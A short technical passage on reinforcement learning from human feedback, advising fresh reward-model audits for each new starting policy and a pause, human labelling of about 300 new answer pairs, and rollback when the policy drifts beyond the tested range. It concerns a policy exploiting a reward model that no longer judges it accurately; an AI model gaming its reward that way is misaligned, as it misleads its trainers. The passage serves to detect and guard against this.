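A new starting policy needs new tests even if the reward model hasn't changed, because training on the same scores can improve one policy and harm another.

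The policy can also move beyond what the audit covered during a single run. If its reward or its divergence from the starting policy goes beyond the range seen in the trial, the team should pause, sample fresh answers from the current checkpoint, and have people label about 300 pairs of them. If the reward model is clearly less accurate on these pairs than on pairs from the starting policy, the team should return to an earlier checkpoint.
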